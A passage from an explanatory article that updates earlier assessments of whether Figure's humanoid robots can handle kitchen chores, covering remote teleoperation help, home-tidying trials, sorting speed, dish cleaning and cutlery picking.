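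Remote help could make an unreliable robot useful much sooner. In the example with a 90% success rate, an operator would need to help with fewer than one load a week, and the owner might never notice. But the owner would have to let a stranger see into the kitchen and control a machine there. The robot also wouldn't count as autonomous under Rivière and Denain's rules, which exclude teleoperated work.

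### Which of the February judgements have newer results overtaken?

In February, Rivière and Denain saw no sign that Figure 03 could tidy in a new place. That changed in September, when the robot completed 56% of its chores in 30 unfamiliar homes during the Helix 2.5 trials. The trials left out kitchens, so their judgement still applies there.

Their estimate of Figure's package-sorting speed is also out of date, since the robots in the May 2026 livestream worked clearly faster than in 2025. A Helix robot can therefore get faster at a repetitive job, but the livestream gives no new measurement of how fast it does dishes.

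The February rating for kitchen cleaning has held up better. Physical Intelligence has since tested longer kitchen jobs, including washing plates and putting them away, which strengthens the evidence for the cleaning and storing part. Figure's living-room robot sprayed and wiped a surface in March, so the company has now shown something close to each part separately, but not one robot loading a dishwasher, scrubbing a pan and wiping the counter in a single run.

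Figure also hasn't answered the objection about cutlery. The hand it designed for its next robot, Figure 04, may help, since Koetsier reports that it can track its fingertips to within millimetres. But picking forks out of a full basket will also depend on whether the cameras can distinguish one handle from another. Adcock hasn't said when Figure will unveil the robot.
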